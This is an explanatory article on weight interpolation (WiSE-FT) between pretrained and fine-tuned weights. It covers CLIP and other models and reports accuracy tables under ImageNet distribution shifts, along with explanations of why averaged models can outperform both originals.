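# Weight interpolation after fine-tuning: robustness to distribution shift, and whether it adds to training-time methods

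## What happens to accuracy under distribution shift when a model is fine-tuned?

Weight interpolation is a method for making fine-tuned neural networks more reliable on unfamiliar data. It averages a network's weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, from before and after fine-tuning. Developers now build most image and language models in two rounds of training. In the first, pretraining, they train a network on a very large and varied body of data. In the second, fine-tuning, they, or others who have the weights, train it further on a smaller dataset for one task. Fine-tuning nearly always raises accuracy on new examples from the same source as that dataset, but it often lowers accuracy on examples of the same task from other sources, such as drawings when the dataset had photographs. Researchers call such a change in the data a distribution shift.

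### CLIP and two ways of fine-tuning it

Much of the evidence comes from CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes pretraining on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Pretraining adjusts both encoders so that an image's vector lies close to the vector of its own caption and far from those of other captions. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, describes the task as finding which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets belongs to a given image.

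A model trained this way can classify images without fine-tuning. The user writes one caption for each of the k classes, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the text encoder turns each caption sᵢ into a vector h(sᵢ). The model also turns the image x into a vector g(x) and predicts the class j with the largest inner product ⟨g(x), h(sⱼ)⟩. This is called zero-shot classification, and a pretrained model that can do it is called a zero-shot model.

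The caption vectors form the columns of a matrix, which acts as a final layer on top of the image encoder. There are two common ways to fine-tune this model. Last-layer fine-tuning changes only the matrix, while end-to-end fine-tuning also changes the encoder. Both use correctly labeled images and reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability.

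### Reference data, shifted data and effective robustness

The reference distribution is the data that fine-tuning targets. A shifted distribution consists of different data for the same task. In most CLIP studies the reference distribution is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with about 1.28 million labelled training images. The studies then test the model, without further training, on some or all of five other datasets:

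- ImageNet-V2 is a close copy of the original test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathered 10,000 new images by repeating ImageNet's own procedure, and existing models still lost 11 to 14 points on them.
- ImageNet-R, which *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced, holds 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes: cartoons, origami, embroidery, tattoos, toys.
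- ImageNet-Sketch, from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, contains sketch-like images and matches the original test set in classes and size.
- ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.
- ImageNet-A contains natural photographs from 200 classes that ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, got wrong.

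All five are natural shifts, meaning that nobody altered the images to make them harder. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise or blur, often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. Most techniques designed to improve robustness did not improve it on the natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data, though it did not always help.

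Raw accuracy on a shifted dataset is an awkward measure of robustness, because models that do better on the reference data usually do better everywhere. Taori and colleagues give a simple example. One model scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% under shift. Another scores 90% and 76%. The second is ahead under shift, but it loses 14 points on the way there and the first loses only 5. To separate the two effects they define effective robustness:

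ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f))

Here f is the model, Acc_ref and Acc_shift are its accuracies on the reference and shifted test sets, and β is a baseline function. Given an accuracy on the reference data, β returns the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model trained only on those data. Researchers find β by plotting shifted accuracy against reference accuracy for many such models and fitting a line. The points lie close to a straight line when both axes use the logit scale, logit(x) = ln(x/(1−x)), which stretches the regions near 0% and 100%. (On ImageNet-A, however, the line bends at the accuracy of ResNet-50 because of how the dataset's collectors chose the images.) A model on the line has ρ = 0.

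For the average of the five shifts, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, fitted

logit(β(x)) = 0.76 · logit(x) − 1.49

One zero-shot CLIP model has 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet and averages 73.3% on the five shifts. The logit of 0.762 is 1.164. Multiplying by 0.76 and subtracting 1.49 gives −0.605, which converts to an accuracy of 35.3%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would therefore score about 35% under shift, so CLIP's effective robustness is 73.3 − 35.3, or about 38 points.

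A change to a model can raise ρ while lowering accuracy on both test sets, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift that an intervention produces. Crabbé and colleagues note that when Shi and colleagues repeated the measurement with captioned web images as a second source distribution alongside ImageNet, they found that no model, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the rest. CLIP's measured robustness therefore depends partly on the choice of reference data. This matters less when comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet, because the plain accuracies already show most of the effect.

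### How much accuracy fine-tuning costs

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, made that comparison on ViT-L/14@336px, the largest of OpenAI's public CLIP models. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Last layer fine-tuned | Fine-tuned end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.1 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
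| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 85.3 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2 | 58.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 70.0 | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 76.1 | 65.4 |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.6 |

End-to-end fine-tuning raises accuracy on ImageNet by 10 points but lowers average accuracy on the five shifted datasets by almost 5. Accuracy rises by more than 6 points on V2, a near-copy of ImageNet, but falls on the other four datasets, including by almost 12 points on ImageNet-A. Fine-tuning only the last layer gives most of the ImageNet gain with a much smaller loss under shift. The original CLIP paper had already reported this pattern for last-layer fine-tuning, with accuracy rising 9.2 points on ImageNet and falling slightly on average under shift. OpenAI compares the effect to a student preparing for an exam by studying only questions from past years.

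Effective robustness falls further than accuracy does. At 86.2% on ImageNet the baseline rises to 47.6%, so ρ drops from about 38 points to about 21. Of those 17 lost points, fewer than 5 are accuracy that the model used to have. The other 12 are improvement that an ordinary model would have shown under shift on its way from 76% to 86%, and that this one did not. (The baseline and the accuracies come from different research groups, so the exact figures deserve less trust than the direction.)

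Recent work reproduces the loss on ViT-B/16, a smaller CLIP model. In *TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 82.8% but lowered average accuracy on four shifts (all but ObjectNet) from 59.5% to 57.1%, with results averaged over three training runs. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), the same model reached 81.3% on ImageNet, while accuracy fell from 77.6% to 65.6% on ImageNet-R and from 50.1% to 36.6% on ImageNet-A. Its average over the same four datasets was 54.5%, a loss of 5 points, compared with 2.4 in *TRACER*. Both experiments used the same pretrained model and fine-tuning data, so the size of the loss must depend heavily on how one fine-tunes.

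The change in accuracy under shift also depends on the pretrained model. Crabbé and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models that had been pretrained on several datasets. For a ViT-B/16 pretrained on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, ImageNet accuracy rose from 67% to 80% and the five-shift average stayed at 56%. A weak ResNet-50, which had little accuracy under shift to lose, improved from 32% to 69% on ImageNet and from 18% to 30% under shift. Even though the LAION model's average under shift held steady, its effective robustness fell from about 28 points to about 17, and fine-tuning typically halved this measure in their experiments.

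Last-layer training can be less robust than end-to-end fine-tuning. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven fine-tuning strategies on six training domains, including photographs, infographics and quick drawings. End-to-end fine-tuning had the highest average accuracy under shift, 73%, and last-layer training had the lowest, 61%. These results only rank the strategies against one another, so they do not contradict the finding that fine-tuning can reduce a strong zero-shot model's accuracy under shift. They do suggest that the ranking in the CLIP table may not hold when the new task differs greatly from the pretraining data and the encoder has to change.

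### Why reference accuracy is a poor guide to the settings

A developer would normally respond to this by choosing the fine-tuning settings more carefully. The most important setting is the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training changes the weights. Developers usually try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out reference data.

Choosing fine-tuning settings by accuracy on the reference data can fail badly. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 for ten passes through ImageNet at learning rates of 3·10⁻⁵ and 3·10⁻⁶. The two models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points under shift. Over a wider range, raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3·10⁻⁵ increased accuracy by 5 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 8 under shift. A similar problem arises when choosing how many layers to train. In *Enabling Validation for Robust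 Few-Shot Recognition* (2025), which deals with fine-tuning on only a few examples per class, each increase in the number of trained layers improved accuracy on reference data and substantially reduced it under shift.

Results from medical imaging support this, with some reservations. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) covers six searches over settings for models that outline polyps or tumours. In five of them, the setting with the best validation score was not the best on at least one shifted test set. Such a mismatch is easy to find when a search has as many as five test sets, and some of the differences were tiny (0.005 and 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1 in one search). So choosing by reference accuracy is often slightly wrong and only sometimes seriously wrong, but the reference data do not show which.

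Xia (2026), in *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, reports a more extreme case, though it concerns transfer to a different task rather than a shift of the same one. Xia fine-tuned CLIP to recognise cat and dog breeds, using either end-to-end training or LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the weights. At their best learning rates, end-to-end training reached 91.2% accuracy on the pets and LoRA reached 91.9%. The pretrained model scored 60% on CIFAR-100, a set of images of everyday objects. That accuracy fell to 5% after end-to-end training and to 52% after LoRA.

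Testing on shifted data would expose such differences, but developers seldom have labelled examples of the conditions a model will meet later. If they choose settings by the score on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A, those datasets become part of the tuning and no longer measure how well the model performs on unfamiliar data. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* proposes a different validation score, which picked learning rates that gave better accuracy on both shifted and unshifted data.

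### Two kinds of remedy

The other response is to change the method so that the results depend less on the settings. Post-hoc methods leave fine-tuning unchanged and repair the model afterwards, without further gradient training. Weight interpolation is the best known. Training-time methods change fine-tuning itself, for example by adding a penalty that keeps the weights or outputs close to those of the pretrained model.

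A developer can fine-tune with a penalty and then average the resulting weights with the pretrained ones, but it is less clear whether combining the two methods is worthwhile. Both keep the final model close to the pretrained one, so they may recover the same lost accuracy, in which case averaging would add nothing that a better choice of penalty would not. They may also preserve different things, and then the gains could add up. Testing this requires comparing the combination with a well-tuned single method, because almost any addition would look useful beside a poorly tuned one.

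## How does weight interpolation work, and what does it gain?

Averaging the weights of models is an old technique in optimisation. In 2021 Wortsman and colleagues used it to counter the loss of robustness to distribution shift that fine-tuning causes. They called the method WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning.

### The procedure

Weight interpolation starts with a zero-shot model, whose weights θ₀ include the image encoder and the classification head, a matrix of caption vectors. For CLIP, Wortsman and colleagues averaged the vectors of 80 differently worded captions to get each class's column in the head. They then fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way to get new weights θ₁, except that the head started from these columns instead of random numbers.

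The second step averages each number in θ₀ with its counterpart in θ₁:

θ(α) = (1−α)θ₀ + αθ₁

The mixing coefficient α is the fine-tuned weights' share of the average. If a weight was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.28 afterwards, α = 0.5 gives 0.24 and α = 0.25 gives 0.22. Trying another α means recomputing the average and testing the result, with no further training. Wortsman and colleagues tested 21 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, whereas testing 21 learning rates would have taken 21 training runs.

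Some networks also store running statistics of their internal signals, which are updated during training but are not weights in the usual sense. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) interpolates both the weights and these statistics in an object detector. Including the statistics did not reduce accuracy on the tuned data, and on one dataset they contributed more to the recovery than the weights did.

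The result is a single network of the original size, so it costs no more to run than the fine-tuned model. An ordinary ensemble runs both models on every input and averages their outputs, which doubles the computation. If fine-tuning has changed only the last layer, the two approaches give identical predictions. Both models then share the encoder g, and the scores for an image x are

g(x)ᵀ((1−α)W₀ + αW₁) = (1−α)g(x)ᵀW₀ + αg(x)ᵀW₁

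where W₀ and W₁ are the heads before and after fine-tuning. The right-hand side is the average of the two models' outputs. The identity fails after end-to-end fine-tuning, because the encoder's output is not a linear function of its weights. There is then no guarantee that the averaged network will work at all. Two networks trained from separate random starting points usually average to one that does no better than guessing. A pretrained model and its fine-tuned descendant, on the other hand, generally do average well.

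Interpolation requires a pretrained model that can already do the task. Many pretrained networks have no head for the new classes, so developers add one with random weights, and at α = 0 the model's predictions are no better than chance. The quality of the zero-shot model also matters. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) applied interpolation at α = 0.5 to models from several fine-tuning methods. Interpolation improved all of them on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and other images that zero-shot CLIP already handles well, but none of them on iWildCam, a wildlife dataset on which zero-shot CLIP does poorly.

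### The curve from zero-shot to fine-tuned

The main experiment of 2021 used CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, fine-tuned end to end on ImageNet. The table follows the model from α = 0 to α = 1, with accuracy in per cent. (The first row differs slightly from the zero-shot figures given earlier, which were OpenAI's own. These come from a rerun by Wortsman and colleagues.)

| α | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A |
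|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 73.3 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 68.5 | 77.6 |
| 0.1 | 80.4 | 75.5 | 74.2 | 89.9 | 63.1 | 70.4 | 79.8 |
| 0.2 | 83.2 | 76.7 | 76.5 | 90.3 | 64.3 | 71.6 | 80.8 |
| 0.3 | 85.1 | 77.3 | 78.3 | 90.3 | 64.9 | 72.1 | 81.0 |
| 0.4 | 86.2 | 77.3 | 79.2 | 89.9 | 65.0 | 71.9 | 80.7 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 |
| 0.6 | 87.1 | 76.0 | 79.2 | 88.5 | 64.1 | 70.1 | 78.2 |
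| 0.7 | 87.1 | 74.9 | 79.1 | 87.0 | 63.1 | 68.9 | 76.5 |
| 0.8 | 86.9 | 73.3 | 78.4 | 85.1 | 61.7 | 67.4 | 73.8 |
| 0.9 | 86.7 | 71.2 | 77.6 | 82.8 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 69.9 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 |
| Best α for each column | 87.1 | 77.4 | 79.5 | 90.3 | 65.0 | 72.1 | 81.0 |

At α = 0.5, the averaged model scored 86.8% on ImageNet and a mean of 76.9% on the five shifted datasets, compared with 86.2% and 68.6% after plain fine-tuning. Accuracy rose on all five, from 2.7 points on V2, a near-copy of ImageNet where fine-tuning had helped, to 14.5 points on ImageNet-A, where fine-tuning had done the most harm. Compared with the zero-shot model, the average gain under shift was 3.6 points, half of which came from V2.

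As α increases from 0 to 0.35, ImageNet accuracy rises from 76.6% to 85.7% and the shift average rises from 73.3% to its peak of 77.4%. Between 0.35 and 0.60 the two trade off slightly, with ImageNet gaining 1.4 points and the shift average losing 1.4. Beyond 0.60, ImageNet accuracy levels off and then declines, while accuracy under shift falls quickly. A developer who cares about both therefore has no reason to choose an α outside the range between 0.35 and 0.60, which rules out both of the original models.

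A fairly wide range of α works well. For α from 0.40 to 0.80, the averaged model did at least as well as the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and at least as well as the zero-shot model under shift. The same was true of the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16 for α from 0.50 to 0.80. At α = 0.5, the averaged ViT-B/16 scored 81.7% on ImageNet and 63.0% under shift, compared with 81.3% and 53.8% after plain fine-tuning.

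For the last row of the table, Wortsman and colleagues used the test results to pick the best α separately for each column, so no single model has all of those accuracies. Accuracy peaks at an α between 0.2 and 0.3 on ImageNet-R, and at 0.5 on V2. The row shows the most that choosing α could achieve, which is only 0.3 points above α = 0.5 on ImageNet and 0.5 points above it on the shift average. Wortsman and colleagues recommended 0.5 for developers who know nothing about the shift their model will face.

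Weight averaging restores effective robustness less than it restores accuracy. Under the baseline Crabbé and colleagues fitted, an ordinary model with 86.8% accuracy on ImageNet would average about 48.5% under shift. The averaged model's effective robustness is therefore about 28 points, compared with 21 after plain fine-tuning and 38 for the zero-shot model. The averaged model is more accurate than the zero-shot model on every test set here, but its advantage over ordinary models of equal ImageNet accuracy is smaller than the zero-shot model's.

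The gains were smaller for a model with only its last layer fine-tuned. At α = 0.5, its average accuracy under distribution shift rose from 72.6% to 75.9%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.7%. At α = 0.8, it kept its ImageNet accuracy (85.3%) and still gained 2.2 points under shift. End-to-end fine-tuning had been less robust than last-layer fine-tuning, but after averaging at α = 0.5 it was more accurate both on ImageNet and under shift.

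Interpolation also made the fine-tuning settings less important. Wortsman and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the stopping point on ViT-B/16, and none of these settings matched the best curve that interpolation produced. Their version of a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights didn't match it either. A high learning rate had greatly reduced accuracy under shift, but interpolation recovered most of the loss. The only alternative that reached the curve was an exponential moving average, which keeps a running mean of the weights during training and gives recent steps more influence. Averaging that running mean with the zero-shot weights could make the model more robust still.

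### Other shifts, and gains without any shift

Four more tests from 2021 involve different kinds of change. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are new test sets for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They repeat CIFAR-10's collection procedure, much as ImageNet-V2 repeats ImageNet's. ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust consist of video frames. The models for the video tests had only their last layer fine-tuned.

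| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 94.4 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 | 96.5 |
| YTBB-Robust | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 | 96.0 |

The 23-point gain on YTBB-Robust is the largest in the paper, but it recovers only part of the 29 points lost in fine-tuning, leaving the averaged model 6 points behind the zero-shot one. Even with the best α, the interpolated model beat the zero-shot model by only 0.2 points. The CIFAR gains are smaller, but there the interpolated model beat both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. Wortsman and colleagues also reported gains on a wildlife and a satellite shift, though later experiments on the same kinds of data have been less favourable.

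More surprisingly, averaging helped on the reference data, where one would expect the fine-tuned model to be hard to beat. On ImageNet and six other datasets, α = 0.5 always improved on plain fine-tuning:

- CIFAR-10 rose from 98.6% to 99.3%, and CIFAR-100 from 92.2% to 93.3%.
- Stanford Cars rose from 91.6% to 93.3%.
- Describable Textures rose from 81.9% to 84.6%.
- SUN397, a collection of scenes, rose from 80.7% to 83.2%.
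- Food-101 rose from 94.4% to 96.1%.

The gains range from 0.6 points on ImageNet to almost 3 points. On CIFAR-10, the gain cuts the number of errors roughly in half. Fine-tuning evidently discards some knowledge that is useful for the target task.

The method can also help when there is little data to fine-tune on. With one labelled example per class and only the last layer fine-tuned, the zero-shot model was better than the fine-tuned one on average. A small α worked best in that case, and larger values worked better as the number of examples grew. With 16 images per ImageNet class, interpolation did better than CoOp, a method that keeps the network's weights fixed and learns the wording of the captions as vectors. After end-to-end fine-tuning and weight averaging, ViT-B/16 scored 72.4% on ImageNet and 78.5% on ImageNet-R, compared with 71.7% and 75.3% for CoOp.

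### Beyond CLIP

Wortsman and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment on four other large models. Like CLIP, ALIGN, BASIC-M and BASIC-L were trained on pairs of images and texts. The fourth, a ViT-H/14, was trained to classify images from JFT-300M, which has about 18,000 classes and no captions. To give it a zero-shot head, the researchers matched 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to JFT classes by hand and counted every image from the other 27 as an error.

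Each cell below gives ImageNet accuracy, then the five-shift average. The last column shows the smallest tested α at which the averaged model was as accurate on ImageNet as the fine-tuned one.

| Model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 | No loss on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3 / 58.1 | 81.3 / 53.8 | 81.7 / 63.0 | α = 0.50: 81.7 / 63.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | 76.6 / 73.3 | 86.2 / 68.6 | 86.8 / 76.9 | α = 0.40: 86.2 / 77.3 |
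| BASIC-L | 85.6 / 84.1 | 87.5 / 76.3 | 87.9 / 83.4 | α = 0.20: 87.5 / 85.0 |
| BASIC-M | 81.4 / 74.5 | 86.2 / 73.2 | 85.6 / 77.3 | α = 0.75: 86.2 / 76.1 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 / 74.6 | 88.2 / 75.0 | 86.3 / 78.4 | α = 0.85: 88.2 / 76.7 |
| ViT-H/14 (JFT) | 72.9 / 65.3 | 85.4 / 69.8 | 82.9 / 72.1 | α = 0.90: 85.4 / 71.2 |

At α = 0.5, every model did better under shift than after plain fine-tuning. Only the two CLIP models and BASIC-L also improved on ImageNet, while the other three lost between 0.6 and 2.5 points. For the JFT model, a value near 0.8 was a better compromise. It gave 85.2% on ImageNet, 0.2 points below the fine-tuned model, and 72.0% under shift, 2.2 points above it. BASIC-L fell slightly short of the zero-shot model under shift at α = 0.5 but beat it at α = 0.2.

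The gain under distribution shift that interpolation achieves without lowering ImageNet accuracy ranges from 1.4 points for the JFT model to 9.2 for CLIP ViT-B/16. It is largest for the models that fine-tuning had damaged most. The two CLIP models and BASIC-L had lost between 4 and 8 points under shift, and interpolation gave them about 9. BASIC-M had lost about 1 point and gained 3. ALIGN and the JFT model had lost nothing and gained less than 2. Their fine-tuning was also gentler, with a maximum learning rate of 5·10⁻⁶, a sixth of the standard rate in the CLIP experiments. Six models with different pretraining are not enough to establish the cause, but the pattern suggests that part of the CLIP gain reflects how harsh the fine-tuning was, and that interpolation would recover less after more careful fine-tuning.

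### Repeating the test on newer models

These models are all several years old. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ImageNet test on a ViT-B/16 from SigLIP 2, a family of image-text models from 2025. It used four of the five shifts, leaving out ObjectNet, and found that α = 0.5 worked best.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 |
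|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.5 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 71.3 | 72.3 | 76.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 91.7 | 75.1 | 89.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 68.9 | 57.2 | 68.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 55.2 | 37.4 | 56.2 |
| Average of the four shifts | 71.8 | 60.5 | 72.8 |

The newer model started with higher accuracy under shift, and fine-tuning lowered that accuracy by 11 points. Averaging recovered all of the loss and added 2 points on ImageNet. Under shift, the averaged model beat the zero-shot model by only 1 point on average, and it was behind on average across the datasets other than V2. It was 2 points behind on ImageNet-R and level on Sketch. The 2021 finding that averaging restores the robustness lost in fine-tuning therefore holds up on this model, but the claim that averaging beats the zero-shot model under shift looks weaker.

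In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the method to networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They fine-tuned these networks on roughly 50 to 100 demonstrations of a new task, such as wiping a whiteboard, recorded in a narrow range of conditions. The averaged network matched the fine-tuned one in those conditions. With new objects, backgrounds or camera angles, it did better than both the fine-tuned and the pretrained networks, and its success rate was about 40% higher on average than that of the best earlier fine-tuning method. They chose α on one unfamiliar scene and tested on others, which is a fairer test than picking the best α from the final results.

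In language models, *OPDArena* (2026) found that moving back toward the pretrained weights can keep much of the gain on the trained task while restoring accuracy on others. The best values of α were between 0 and 1 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, the best values were above 1, so continuing past the trained weights worked better than moving back.

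Two experiments from November 2026 found no benefit. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) fine-tuned the large-v3 speech recogniser and tried five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7. On the main test set, errors increased steadily as the weights moved back toward the pretrained model, and plain fine-tuning was best. On a separate test of Turkish speech, used as the shifted data, the averaged model got 8.71% of words wrong. The two original models got 7.95% and 9.18%, so the averaged model fell between them rather than improving on both.

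*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) interpolated between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights of a text model that makes decisions in a single pass. As with CLIP, the results curved above the straight line between the two ends, by 6.9 points at the halfway model. But fine-tuning had raised accuracy on both tests, from 72.9% to 92.6% on English test sets and from 61.2% to 73.6% on a multilingual one. Moving back toward the pretrained weights therefore only gave up part of the gain, with the halfway model reaching 71.7% on the multilingual set.

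## Why can an average of two models beat both of them?

Averaging the weights of the largest CLIP model before and after fine-tuning produced a model that beat both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned versions on ImageNet and on all five shifted datasets. This doesn't always happen: the halfway version of the speech recogniser had an accuracy on Turkish between those of the two models it averaged. The reason an average can beat both models is clearest when fine-tuning changes only the last layer.

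### When fine-tuning changes only the last layer

Averaging the weights then gives the same scores as averaging the two models' outputs, because the scores are linear in the last layer's weights. Wortsman and colleagues prove that the same holds for a whole network if its outputs f change linearly with its weights along the path from θ₀ to θ₁. That assumption means that f(θ) = f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀) at every point on the path, where the gradient ∇f(θ₀) gives the rate at which the outputs change with each weight. The averaged weights lie at θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀), so

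f(θ(α)) = f(θ₀) + α∇f(θ₀)ᵀ(θ₁ − θ₀) = (1−α)f(θ₀) + αf(θ₁)

The last step holds because, under the same assumption, ∇f(θ₀)ᵀ(θ₁ − θ₀) equals f(θ₁) − f(θ₀).

Averaging the scores of two models can help only if they make different mistakes. Wortsman and colleagues compared the zero-shot model with the last-layer fine-tuned model and found many images, in both the reference and the shifted data, that only one of them classified correctly.

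The average's prediction also depends on which model is more confident when the two disagree. Wortsman and colleagues measured confidence by the margin, the gap between a model's highest and second-highest scores. The fine-tuned model had the larger average margin on ImageNet, but the zero-shot model had the larger one under distribution shift. So when the two disagreed, the average at α = 0.5 agreed more often with the zero-shot model than with the fine-tuned one on every shifted dataset except ImageNet-V2, a near-copy of ImageNet.

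An example with invented scores shows how this works. Two models each classify two images as dog or cat, and both images show dogs. Each cell gives the score for dog, then the score for cat.

| Image | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Average (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 2.0 / 2.4 | 5.0 / 2.0 | 3.5 / 2.2 |
| Sketch of a dog | 4.0 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 2.0 |

The zero-shot model gets the photo wrong by 0.4, and the fine-tuned model gets the sketch wrong by 1.0. In both cases the other model is right by 3.0, so the average is right on both images. Any α between 0.12 and 0.75 gives two correct answers. If the fine-tuned model were far more confident in its mistake, scoring the sketch 1.0 for dog and 6.0 for cat, α would have to be below 0.375 for the average to classify the sketch correctly, and an equal average would get it wrong.

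Models can complement each other in this way even if their weights are unrelated. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the outputs of zero-shot CLIP with those of EfficientNet-L2, a separately trained network. EfficientNet-L2 alone scored 88.3% on ImageNet and 71.5% on average under distribution shift, while CLIP alone scored 76.6% and 73.3%. When EfficientNet-L2's outputs made up three quarters of the average, the combination scored 88.6% and 76.5%, better than either model on both measures. The gain came purely from combining different predictions, because networks with different architectures have no matching weights to average. Both networks therefore had to run on every image.

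### Why averaging whole networks works at all

After end-to-end fine-tuning, the outputs are no longer linear in the weights, so averaging could in principle destroy the network. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), where the units multiply the input by 1 and −1. Swapping the units changes the weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function unchanged. Averaging the two sets of weights gives 0 and 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

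Networks trained from separate random starts can have mismatches like this throughout, but fine-tuning starts from units that pretraining has already formed and usually changes them only a little.

Two sets of weights are linearly mode-connected if accuracy stays high along the whole straight line between them. If accuracy drops sharply along it, there is a barrier between them. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned the same pretrained network twice and generally found no barrier between the results. They concluded that the pretrained weights guide training into the same flat basin, a region of weights where the loss is low. They also conjectured that the average of two solutions lies nearer the centre of the basin and may work better on new data.

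Later experiments support the importance of a common starting point. In *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025), averaging image models fine-tuned from different pretrained networks never gave more than 1% accuracy, about the same as random guessing. These averages combined several networks at once, which may be harder than combining two. Averaging models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network sometimes helped when they differed only in random seed, but nearly always reduced accuracy when their fine-tuning settings differed.

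Language models show a similar limit. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model can end in a few separate basins. Models in the same basin tended to behave alike under distribution shift. Differences in the order of the networks' units did not seem to cause the separation, because a method for matching units between two networks found them already in the same order.

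Unlike all these cases, weight interpolation uses the starting point itself as one of its two models. Neyshabur and colleagues' result makes it plausible that the path from there to the fine-tuned weights has no barrier, but they did not test that path.

### Accuracy along the path

Wortsman and colleagues did test it, and they reported two observations. Let Acc(θ) be the accuracy of a network with weights θ on a given dataset. On ImageNet and each of the five shifts, for all α from 0 to 1,

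Acc((1−α)θ₀ + αθ₁) ≥ (1−α)Acc(θ₀) + αAcc(θ₁)

The right-hand side is a straight line between the accuracies of the two models. Using the fine-tuned model on a random share α of the images and the zero-shot model on the rest gives an accuracy on that line, without averaging weights. For the largest CLIP model at α = 0.5, the line is at 81.4% on ImageNet and about 71% on the shift average. The averaged model was more than 5 points above the line on both.

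The other observation is stronger. On each of these datasets, some α strictly between 0 and 1 gives

Acc((1−α)θ₀ + αθ₁) > max{Acc(θ₀), Acc(θ₁)}

(Wortsman and colleagues write ≥ and allow α to be 0 or 1, but then the better of the two models always satisfies the condition.) This does not follow from the first observation, because a curve can lie well above the straight line and still never rise above its higher end, as happened with the text model that makes decisions in a single pass.

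Both observations are empirical, and no theorem guarantees either for a real network. When the two models are about equally accurate, the first observation amounts to linear mode connectivity. Connectivity therefore explains why the averaged network still works, but not why it beats both originals.

### Images that both models get wrong

With three or more classes, the averaged model can be right even when both of the original models are wrong, which is impossible with only two classes, as in the dog-and-cat example. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, sorted test images by whether the zero-shot, fine-tuned and averaged versions of CLIP ViT-B/16 classified them correctly. The averaged model was right on many images that both of the others got wrong, especially under distribution shift. It was wrong while both others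 were right on only about 0.5% of each dataset. Lin and colleagues used that figure as an estimate of random changes, and a substantial gain remained after they subtracted it.

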